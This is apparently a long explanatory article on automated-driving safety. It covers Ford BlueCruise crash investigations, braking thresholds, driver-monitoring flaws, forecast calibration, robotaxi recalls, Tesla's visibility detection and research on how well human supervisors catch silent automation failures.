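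Ford gave the same reason for the cut-off in its cruise control. It was concerned that the software would mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, and that sudden braking for no visible reason would endanger the traffic behind. It added that the risk of picking the wrong target grows with distance, and a fast car has to react from further away. Cruise control has to react from even further away than emergency braking does, because it slows the car more gently. At 0.3 g, for example, stopping from 71 mph takes about 560 feet. In Philadelphia, the curve and crest of the road limited a driver's view of the Elantra's position to about 524 feet.

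The concern about false alarms is reasonable, because stopped cars in fast lanes are rare. Suppose a radar system classifies a million stationary objects, of which 100 are stopped cars in the lane. If it is right about 99% of the cars and 99% of the other objects, it flags 99 cars and raises 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1% of the objects it flags are stopped cars.

### When is it worth braking?

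Whether a 1% probability of a real hazard justifies an emergency stop depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, C_false the harm from braking for nothing, and C_miss the harm from failing to brake for a real hazard. For simplicity, assume that braking prevents the collision and that correct decisions cause no harm.

- If the car brakes, it makes an error only when there is no hazard, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false.
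- If it does not brake, it makes an error only when the hazard is real, so the expected cost is *p* × C_miss.

Braking is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × C_false is less than *p* × C_miss. Rearranged, the rule is to brake when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The threshold is 1% if a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 0.01% if it is 10,000 times as bad.

Hitting a stopped car at 70 mph is very likely to kill someone, while most needless stops only frighten people, so a ratio of 10,000 seems plausible. At that ratio, the invented car should brake on its radar signal alone, because 1% is far above the 0.01% threshold. Yet manufacturers are reluctant to let their cars do this, and they have some good reasons.

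False alarms can be dangerous. A car that brakes hard at 70 mph for a bridge may be hit from behind, and in the invented case it would brake needlessly about 100 times for every stopped car it found. Drivers would also lose patience, and Ford lets them switch off emergency braking until they next start the car. While it is off, the system won't brake for real hazards either. Uber also worried about needless braking when it added the one-second delay that contributed to the crash in Tempe.

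Sensor fusion is meant to ease this trade-off. Suppose the invented car also has a camera with the same error rates, and brakes only if both sensors flag the object. If their errors are independent, the camera removes 99% of the radar's false alarms. About 98 real cars and 100 false alarms remain, so *p* rises from 1% to roughly 50%. But the car now misses any hazard that either sensor misses, so it can detect no more hazards than its weaker sensor does. If the camera recognises only 60% of stopped cars at night, the combined system finds about 59% of them, whereas the radar alone would have found 99%. In Philadelphia, the weaker sensor seems to have been the camera.

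Designers can also set a lower threshold for responses that do less harm when they are mistaken. A needless chime is much less harmful than a needless emergency stop, and Ford's collision warning does not need a minimum confidence level. The lower threshold did not help in Philadelphia, because the system could not warn about the Elantra before detecting it.

C_miss depends on the driver, because in a Level 2 car a missed hazard leads to a crash only if the driver misses it too. Suppose again that a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. If drivers notice and avoid 99.5% of the stopped cars that the system misses, the average miss is only 50 times as bad as a needless stop. The threshold rises to about 2%, and the hypothetical car should no longer brake on radar alone. If drivers avoid only half of those stopped cars, the average miss is 5,000 times as bad as a needless stop and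 the threshold falls to 0.02%, so the car should brake.

A high threshold therefore relies on the driver, which makes sense if people who use the system watch the road closely but becomes dangerous if the system itself makes them less attentive. The NTSB does not report what probabilities Ford used, how serious it considered each kind of error, or whether it reasoned this way at all. In June 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) told Ford to provide much of the evidence needed to find out, including its engineering justification for any speed thresholds that restrict braking and its research on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene.

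### What the drivers were doing

The driver in the San Antonio crash, aged 44, had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He was on his way home to Houston and was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. Police saw no signs of intoxication.

The Mach-E's driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column to track where the driver is looking. It alerts the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. In San Antonio, it alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds before he hit the Honda, he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. (One passage in the NTSB's report gives the total time on the road as at most 0.4 seconds, but the road glances add up to 1 second.) He told the police,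 "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The system gave no alert in those five seconds. It rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, because any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds normally restarted its five-second timer. Under that rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for just under five seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, watching the road about 4% of the time, and never get an alert.

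The timer counts a 0.2-second glance as checking the road, but that is rarely long enough to notice that a car ahead is not moving. At night, the main clue is that the car seems to grow larger, which takes time to see. People are also bad at spotting things they do not expect. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the hazards, even obvious ones. Stopped cars are so uncommon on a fast, quiet road that both the driver and the software tend to dismiss weak evidence of one.

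The NTSB estimates that the driver spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates cars for safety, gives its top marks only to systems that also warn drivers when their glances away from the road add up, such as to 10 seconds in any 30. It requires a two-second look at the road to reset that count. A system built to this standard would probably have warned him again before the crash, although he had already received two alerts and gone back to the screen.

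The driver in the Philadelphia crash was 23 and had been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. Tests also found the main active ingredient of cannabis, but its effect on her is hard to judge because nobody recorded when the sample was taken. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and doing no more than 64 mph.

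She got one alert, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded her eyes as on the road and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a picture its camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, which the NTSB thinks was probably a phone. Investigators never got access to her phone. Her call records show that she was not talking or texting through the network, but she may have been using an app.

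To see whether the system could have missed a phone, investigators sat a man in a parked Mach-E in the same position as the driver and had him hold a phone where she had held the object. Whenever he looked at it, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen. When he put the phone away and looked at the top of the steering wheel, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road. The test involved only one person, who was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that the system could make this mistake, but not that it did on the night of the crash.

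The driver-monitoring system can make the same kind of error as the collision software. It measures the direction of the driver's eyes to infer attention. In Philadelphia, it may have measured the direction correctly and still been wrong about what the driver was looking at. It was also not designed to detect drunkenness, so the direction of her gaze would have revealed little about whether she was fit to drive. In both cars, the monitoring system reported no problem with the driver's attention up to the moment of impact.

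### The driver's share and the design's

The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond to the stopped vehicles.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Why the driver did not respond | Distraction, likely by the navigation display, stemming from overreliance on BlueCruise | Alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis; distraction, likely by a phone, stemming from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it |
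| Contributing factors | The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda's position, possibly because its driver was drunk | Driving about 27 mph over the limit; Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise properly to its speed-limiting function |

The case for treating the drivers as the main cause is that supervising the car is their job at Level 2, and both had been alerted less than half a minute earlier. The stopped cars were also avoidable. In San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford steered around the Honda in a car without even basic cruise control. In Philadelphia, the Genesis also got past the Elantra but then crashed into the barriers, so avoiding the Elantra at the last moment was not easy even for a driver who saw it.

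The Philadelphia driver's choices would have been dangerous in any car, but the design made some of them easier. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph and did not lower that limit for the roadworks. The Mach-E has a function that adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and the car's speed indicates that the function was off. Even with it on, drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 20 mph, so it could still have been travelling at 65 mph.

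The San Antonio crash is the stronger case against the design. The driver was apparently sober, knew the system well and was about 5 mph over the limit. He was using the car's own screen for directions, and none of his last three looks at it lasted more than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for the design of such displays. He was plainly not watching the road well enough, but the monitoring system accepted his behaviour in those seconds as attentive. At the speed he was driving, the cruise control would not have slowed for the Honda under any circumstances, and this limitation was not in the manual.

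Oddly, the NTSB lists the car's failure to detect the obstacle as a contributing factor in San Antonio but not in Philadelphia, where the evidence for that failure is much stronger. The most likely reason is that alcohol and speed seemed enough to explain the Philadelphia crash, but neither explains why the Ford recorded no car ahead while its camera was photographing one.

Ford did more than some of its rivals to keep drivers attentive. The NTSB credits it with restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads and with using a camera to monitor drivers, when other manufacturers had relied only on steering-wheel sensors. The crashes are more worrying because they happened on approved roads with the camera working. The board asked Ford to fix the glance timer and the confusion over phones in its new cars.

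Other drivers also appear to have misunderstood what the cars would do. When NHTSA reviewed crashes of Fords with partial automation, it found four more in which the car hit a stopped or slow vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise. In 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash, it also found a pattern of complaints that the cruise control had failed to slow for stopped or slow-moving cars. The owners often wrote that they had not expected this and had avoided a collision only because they or the emergency braking system braked hard. These complaints suggest that some drivers learned about the limits of the cruise control only when it failed to slow down, but they cannot show how often such failures occur, because people rarely report an uneventful drive.

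## How can a confident prediction hide an error?

The NTSB thinks the Ford in Philadelphia did not brake partly because its software had too little confidence that the stopped car was a threat. Overconfidence can be just as dangerous. If a car's software predicts a 99% chance that the bus ahead will keep moving, nothing prompts the car to slow down or alert anyone, so it will drive normally until the bus stops.

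### Forecasting where others will go

Early forecasting software produced a single most likely path for each road user. This works badly when the road user has a real choice. If a cyclist approaching a fork is equally likely to go left or right, the path with the smallest average error runs between the two, across the traffic island, where the cyclist will almost certainly not ride. *AeroCast* (2026), which applies road-forecasting methods to flying obstacles, cites this averaging as the reason researchers switched to predicting several candidate paths.

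Newer software gives each possible movement a probability, such as 60% straight on, 30% left and 10% stopping. It also puts a margin of error around each future position, usually an ellipse that should contain the person with a stated probability. The planning software then tests the car's options against these forecasts. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) built a simulated robot that works this way for *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*. Its software tracks pedestrians for 3.2 seconds and forecasts their positions for the next 4.8 seconds. The robot must keep a minimum distance from each forecast position and the probability of a collision below a set limit.

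A wrong probability directly affects the vehicle's behaviour, as Uber's wrong path forecasts did in Tempe. Yet the usual tests of forecasting software barely cover the probabilities. Researchers measure the distance between the forecast and the real path, and when the software forecasts several paths, they often score only the closest one. A system that gave that path a 1% chance then gets the same score as one that gave it 90%. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues found that most leading predictors of the type they studied came with no check of their stated confidence.

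### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers sort a large number of forecasts into bins by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of forecasts that came true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of forecasts in bin *m*, N is the total number of forecasts, accₘ is the share of the bin's forecasts that came true, and confₘ is the bin's average stated confidence. An ECE of zero means that in every bin, the average confidence equaled the share of forecasts that came true.

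Suppose a system makes 10,000 forecasts at 99% confidence and 9,000 come true. The planning software allows for 100 errors but gets 1,000, ten times as many, yet the ECE is only 0.09. A system with 59% confidence and 50% accuracy has the same ECE, but its errors are only about 1.2 times as frequent as its confidence implies. The first system is much worse for safety. A car that brakes when the chance of a collision exceeds 2%, one of the thresholds worked out for the Fords, will not brake for a hazard that it rates at 1% when the true chance is 10%.

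A good average can also hide the conditions in which a system fails. Suppose software assigns 99% confidence to every prediction. It is right 99.5% of the time in clear weather and 89.5% of the time in low sun, which accounts for 5% of its predictions. Overall it is right 99% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its error rate in low sun is 10.5%, more than ten times the 1% that its confidence implies.

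The same problem affects conformal prediction, a popular way to put a guarantee on forecasts. Engineers measure a predictor's errors on past cases, then draw a region around each new forecast wide enough to have covered, say, 95% of those errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses the method to aim for a chosen coverage at each moment of the forecast. This coverage is "marginal", which means it holds on average over all cases if new cases resemble the old ones. A 95% region could still miss the actual outcome far more than 5% of the time when the sun is low.

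### Why margins of error come out too small

Many predictors describe a future position with a two-dimensional bell curve. Let D be the distance between the pedestrian's actual position and the centre of the forecast, measured in standard deviations. If the forecast is calibrated, the probability that D² is at most *c* is 1 − e^(−c/2). For 95%, *c* is about 6, so the edge of the ellipse lies about 2.4 standard deviations from the centre. If the software's standard deviation is half what it should be, that edge is only about 1.2 true standard deviations from the centre. The "95%" ellipse then contains the pedestrian only 53% of the time, and a car could plan a path close to its edge.

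Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trace such errors to the usual training target, negative log-likelihood, which penalises a network for giving a low probability to what actually happened. One part of the penalty falls as the ellipse shrinks, while the other rises more steeply for a miss when the ellipse is small. The researchers argue that training can fail to balance the two parts and produce ellipses that are much too small or too large. *DD-MDN* (2026) uses the same target to produce calibrated forecasts because, in theory, the penalty is lowest when the forecast matches the true distribution. Both views may be right, because the theory concerns an average over unlimited data. A network trained on a few thousand paths tends to fit those paths more closely than new ones, and so to learn ellipses that are too small.

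Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues instead trained networks to match the observed spread of D² to the theoretical curve, with a separate penalty for errors in the centre. This made the stated confidence of several predictors more reliable on recordings of real pedestrians. They also used these recordings to create 268 scenes for the simulated robot to cross. The robot's plans succeeded more often with calibrated forecasts, but its routes were longer. Some loss of efficiency is expected, since a robot that allows for more uncertainty has to leave more room.

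### Noisy scenes and unfamiliar ones

Forecasts can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the software is trained. For example, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may or may not step out. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the software has learned. If the training data contain nobody carrying a wardrobe on their back, the software has little basis for labelling such a person or predicting their path, though more examples would help.

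The bell-curve margins above mainly capture aleatoric uncertainty, such as how hard it is to predict a waiting pedestrian's next move. A network can learn this from thousands of examples, but it can't learn in the same way how wrong it will be about things missing from its data.

A classifier can even give an unfamiliar object a very high confidence. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each label and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

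pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

The probabilities must add up to 100%, and they depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose the labels are "sign", "vehicle" and "pedestrian". A clear image of a sign scores 8, 2 and 1, which gives "sign" a probability of 99.7%. The man with the wardrobe scores 1, −5 and −6. Each score is 7 lower, which may be a clue that no label fits him well, but the differences are the same, so the network also gives "sign" a probability of 99.7% for him. Unfamiliar objects can produce high scores too, because training never corrected the network's answers for them. An extra label such as "other" helps only if the network has learned to use it for objects of this kind.

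One remedy is to train several networks separately and compare their answers, which tend to differ more on unfamiliar scenes than on familiar ones. *AeroCast* credits these "deep ensembles" with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, but notes that running several networks takes more memory and computing power, which are limited on board a vehicle.

### An articulated bus and a towed pickup truck

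Two companies recalled driverless-car software after a total of three collisions, which they attributed to wrong forecasts. Nobody was killed or injured.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) attributes the crash to a prediction error. The car's software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop ahead. The bus then moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would move with it, so the car braked too late.

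The rear section was in view and slowing, but Cruise's software relied on its forecast for a part of the bus it could no longer detect. Uber's software had nearly the opposite fault in Tempe, where it kept discarding what it had measured. Claims Journal (2023) reported that the bus collision did moderate damage to the Cruise car. Cruise had introduced the faulty code in January and replaced it two days after the crash, in a recall that covered 300 systems.

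In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it, where the first robotaxi hit it from behind. The tow truck did not stop, and the second robotaxi hit the pickup several minutes later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes both collisions as low-speed contacts between vehicles travelling in the same direction. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

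Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Waymo did not publish the path the software had predicted. A plausible explanation is that the software expected the pickup to move roughly in line with its body or wheels, as vehicles normally do, when it was going wherever the tow truck pulled it.

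The second collision is more troubling for anyone who relies on average error rates, because cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. If 1% of a fleet's forecasts are wrong, those errors will not be spread evenly over its trips. A single unusual vehicle can cause a wrong forecast in every car that meets it.

Neither company disclosed the probability its software assigned to the wrong forecast, so these cases do not prove miscalibration. A probability of 60% would suggest that the planner took too great a risk, while 99% would suggest that the forecast was overconfident. Both recall filings also list "NR", for "not reported", in the space for any warning that can occur before the defect causes trouble.

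### Did Tesla's system detect that it could not see?

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y struck and killed Johna Story, 71, at high speed on an Arizona highway. She had got out of her car to help direct traffic around an earlier crash, which had happened in blinding sun glare. The Tesla was using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which, despite its name, is a partial automation system that the driver must supervise. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes this as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

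Bloomberg later published video from the car. According to Carscoops, direct sunlight obscured the road before the crash. Futurism reports that the car veered left moments before the impact, as a man was waving it down. The swerve suggests that the software or the driver had detected the man, but it does not show whether the system had detected that its view was poor.

When Tesla began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras could not see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviews nine crashes, including Story's. In these, the agency found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. In further crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also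 lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The system therefore probably did not recognise the glare in time to help Story. This is an inference, because NHTSA's finding covers the crashes as a group and the agency has not published the alert record from the fatal crash.

The degradation detector is a kind of classifier, with the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as emergency braking. Drivers head into low sun every day, and an alert each time would soon annoy them. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla to supply the detector's thresholds and its counts of correct alerts, false alerts and misses, and to describe any trade-offs that arose from reducing needless braking in poor visibility. In 2024, Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which made even a correct detection easier to overlook. NHTSA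 also asked Tesla to explain those changes.

NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. Tesla's publicity may have contributed to the misunderstanding. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether the claim is accurate.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors that FSD would not be available in cars whose cameras could not see clearly, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*. He gave the example of a build-up of residue, a lasting obstruction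 that is probably easier to detect than a sudden burst of glare.

The investigation is still open, as far as public records show. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek. The latest official step is NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, which gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the July letter's 24 requests. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall since then. Tesla settled a lawsuit by Story's daughter on undisclosed terms.

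### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

Tesla's detector is a runtime monitor, a function that checks the driving software while the car is moving. Runtime monitors for forecasts are still uncommon. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) states that most current methods cannot identify when a forecast has become unreliable.

Nobody can check a forecast until the future arrives. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that tests predictions against movements that have already happened. The monitor takes the path a road user has just followed, forecasts the second half from the first, and compares the result with the actual path. It then calculates how much the error would change the network's final layer if the network were still being trained. A large change suggests that the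 scene differs from the training data. The method leaves the original predictor unchanged, and it improved the detection of unfamiliar situations on two driving datasets.

A monitor must also decide how much evidence to wait for. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats entry into an unfamiliar scene as a change in the pattern of forecasting errors, and uses a statistical method called CUSUM to find it. In its basic form, CUSUM keeps a running total:

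Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(eₜ) / f(eₜ)])

Here eₜ is the latest error, f(eₜ) is how likely such an error is in familiar scenes, and g(eₜ) is how likely it is in unfamiliar ones. Errors typical of unfamiliar scenes raise the total, and the monitor sounds an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*. Suppose the monitor takes ten independent readings a second, and each reading in an unfamiliar scene adds 0.5 on average. Standard approximations then give these figures:

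| Threshold *h* | Delay before a true alarm | Average time to a false alarm, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 second | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 2 seconds | 37 minutes |
| 15 | 3 seconds | 91 hours |

Waiting one more second makes false alarms much rarer. But a car at 71 mph covers about 95 metres in three seconds, and in Philadelphia the last chance to brake came about two seconds before impact. Real errors also tend to come in runs rather than independently, so false alarms are more frequent than in the table.

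### Monitoring for missed people

A monitor that looks only for unusual scenes will overlook mistakes in ordinary ones. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict directly whether an object detector had missed a person. Their monitor compares the detector's internal representation of an image with that of a general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two differ too much.

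The new monitor was tested on 2,693 everyday photographs, with its alarm threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector found 64.3% of the people without a monitor, and 84.5% of those in the images that the new monitor accepted. Three established methods for spotting unfamiliar images raised the figure only to about 65%, which suggests that most of the misses occurred in ordinary scenes. In images with rain, snow or fog, the detector found 71.4% of the people when the new monitor was used, against about 68% with the established methods. A car would still need a safe response to rejected images, such as slowing down, and the detector missed roughly one person in six even in the accepted everyday photographs.

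Monitors can also use the stream of images a car receives. *TRIM* (2026) tracks the internal activity of a lidar-based detector over several frames, on the theory that many failures build up gradually as an object disappears from view or a sensor degrades. It identified missed objects better than a matching monitor that used one frame at a time.

### What a 93.5% catch rate means

The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) checks the detector's output against a written rule instead of estimating whether the detector is right. The rule requires any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

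They tested it on a camera-based pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. In 100 runs with good visibility, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100, they added rain, fog, glare and objects that partly hid the pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of these runs without giving any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures, or 93.5%. In one of the failures it caught, glare blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised the alarm because a person it had been tracking nearby had vanished. It could not have detected the failure if the glare had hidden the person from the start.

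The 93.5% catch rate is based on only 31 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 79% and 99%. Yang and Wang also judged the detector by the same rule that the monitor enforces, which made a high score more likely. Some of the failures were mild. In one, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian, and the detector became less confident for three frames but did not lose the person.

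The absence of false alarms in 100 runs is also only limited reassurance, since by Yang and Wang's calculation the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Even a low rate can produce mostly false alarms when the failures are rare, as with stopped cars in fast lanes. If one scene in 10,000 contains a silent failure, a rate of 3.6% would mean about 385 false alarms for every failure caught. At 0.01%, about half the alarms would still be false. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% by the same calculation would take about 37,000 runs without a false alarm.

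The monitor missed two failures. In both, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects already classified as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check, and the misclassifications became silent failures.

Yang and Wang also propose a rule that the detector must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can enforce this because it has the correct label for every object. A car on a real road doesn't, so it needs a second source of evidence. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the outputs of different perception models and flags disagreements. The monitor worked in a first, qualitative trial, but quantitative tests on public roads are still to come. Like a comparison of camera and radar, it fails if the models make the same mistake.

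## How well do people catch errors that give no warning?

If neither the driving software nor its monitor detects an error, the last check is usually a person. In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that person is often poorly prepared, and *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates her argument. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem bigger. Designers automate a job because a machine can do it more reliably or cheaply than an operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's contribution therefore matters more as the system becomes more advanced.

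*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) applies this irony to driving. The better the automation, the less closely drivers watch it and the traffic, and the less able they are to take back control. This inattention can cancel out an improvement in the technology. Suppose a new version misses a tenth as many stopped cars as the old one. If drivers come to trust it and overlook 5% of those misses instead of 0.5%, the number of crashes stays the same.

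### What a takeover request does for the driver

To correct an automated car's error, a driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to intervene, and then brake or steer. A takeover request makes noticing much easier, because a chime can alert a driver who is looking at a phone. It also largely settles whether to intervene, because it means the driver must take over now. The driver still has to look up, work out what is ahead and choose a response.

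Without a takeover request, the driver must notice the error from the road scene or the car's movement. A Level 2 car handles many hazards itself, so a driver who sees a hazard must also judge whether the car will handle it, which manual driving never requires. It is also hard to know when to intervene, because acting early will often interrupt a system that was about to brake, and waiting for proof of an error may leave too little time to respond.

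### When the car drifts out of its lane

Most research on handoffs has used takeover requests, and it shows that drivers struggle to resume control safely even when they receive one. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) studied failures without these requests in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns after silent automation failures* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks). Thirty people each supervised two automated drives in a simulator. In each drive, the automation failed six times without warning, three times on a bend and three times on a straight. One drive included a task that required people to keep watching the road. The other added a visual task on the centre console.

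The drivers took back control after all 360 failures, in an average of 1.49 seconds when they only had to watch the road and 2.18 seconds with the console task. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but its conclusions make clear which is which.) Louw and colleagues had complete data for 356 failures, and in 50 of them the centre of the car still crossed into another lane. The console task was running in 35 of those cases. In the other 15, drivers had mostly been looking at the road.

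The car's movement was an important clue. Drivers responded in 1.52 seconds on average on a bend, where a car that stops steering soon points the wrong way, and in 2.41 seconds on a straight, where it may hold its course for a while. Some drivers also looked away from the road to find out what the automation was doing, just when the car needed steering. In the drive without the console task, the share of their gaze on the road fell from 75% before a failure to 64% in the two seconds after it, while the share on the dashboard display and steering wheel rose from 19% to 33%.

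In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had 20 people supervise a simulated car on a bend at 18 mph, in 192 short trials each. They varied how quickly the car drifted. In the most severe failure, the car would have left the road in 2.2 seconds if nobody had steered. Drivers left the road in nine trials, or 0.25%.

The researchers measured each driver's safety margin, the time the car still had before it would leave the road when the driver took over. If F is the time that the failure allowed in total, the average margin in seconds was about

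margin = 0.33 + 0.36 × F.

The driver's reaction time is the time the failure allowed (F) minus the margin left. When a failure allowed three seconds, drivers reacted in about 1.6, leaving a margin of 1.4. When it allowed six, they reacted in about 3.5, leaving 2.5. They used nearly two-thirds of the extra three seconds, probably because drivers add up evidence as it arrives, and a slower drift gives them less evidence each second.

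In half the trials, people also listened for certain letters in a stream of spoken letters. This task did not require them to look away, but it cut the margin by about a tenth of a second and made their first steering correction about 12% smaller. Chance variation had a larger effect, with about 61% of the spread in margins coming from differences between the same person's trials and 35% from differences between people. Choosing better drivers would remove only part of the risk, because the same person's reaction speed varies from one failure to the next.

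These drivers experienced repeated failures on an empty road. To estimate the effect of surprise, Mole and colleagues added a one-second delay to their model, based on research on takeover requests. On a typical motorway bend, a car that stops steering leaves its lane in 2.7 seconds, and without the delay the average driver takes over 1.3 seconds before that. Steering back takes about half a second, but the delay leaves only 0.3 seconds, so the average driver is too late. For this bend and a tighter one on a rural road, the model predicts that more than 75% of failures would take the car out of its lane.

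That prediction shows how little margin for error drivers have, but the figure is uncertain because the rural failure is more abrupt than any the researchers tested. Their simulator also lacked the motion and vehicle sounds that might alert a real driver sooner.

### Drivers who looked at the hazard and hit it

Victor and colleagues, who all worked for Volvo Cars, ran three test-track experiments on how drivers respond to a surprise, with 106 drivers in total. Each driver supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, much as the swerving Genesis revealed the Elantra in Philadelphia.

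Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers explicitly told them about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, which is hard to explain by inattention in the usual sense. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. The count includes collisions with the bag, which some drivers may have thought was safe to hit.

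Holding the wheel did not seem to help either. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) compared drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel with drivers who did not. Again, the vehicle ahead pulled aside after half an hour to reveal an object that the automation did not detect. Pipkorn and colleagues found that the requirement made no difference to how the 76 drivers responded. The matching numbers, design and researchers suggest that this is a second analysis of the same drivers, so it should not count as independent confirmation of the crash rate.

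Victor and colleagues blame a mismatch of expectations, in which drivers saw the object but did not realise they had to act. This fits a theory that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman, Nilsson et al., 2018) applies to driving, in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and works to reduce the error in its predictions. Someone driving manually is alarmed when a stopped car grows larger in the windscreen, but a supervisor who expects the automation to brake sees nothing unusual until the braking should have started. Mole and colleagues describe a model of braking that adds up only the growth the driver does not expect. It reproduces the slower reactions that researchers have measured when cruise control fails silently.

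An invented example shows how waiting for an automated system to act can lead to a crash. A car is doing 50 mph and normally starts to brake 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. Its driver sees one at 90 metres and keeps watching it, expecting the car to slow. At 60 metres the car doesn't brake, and the driver takes a second and a half to realise this and brake. The car then has about 26 metres left and needs about 32 to stop, so it hits the vehicle at roughly 20 mph. Someone driving manually who also watched the vehicle throughout, but began to react at 90 metres and took just as long to brake, would stop with about 25 metres to spare.

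Supervisors also have less information than drivers. A person who steers can use their own steering to predict how the car will move. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* argues that automation removes this signal and so makes the car's path harder to judge. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, in hands-off Level 2 driving than in manual driving.

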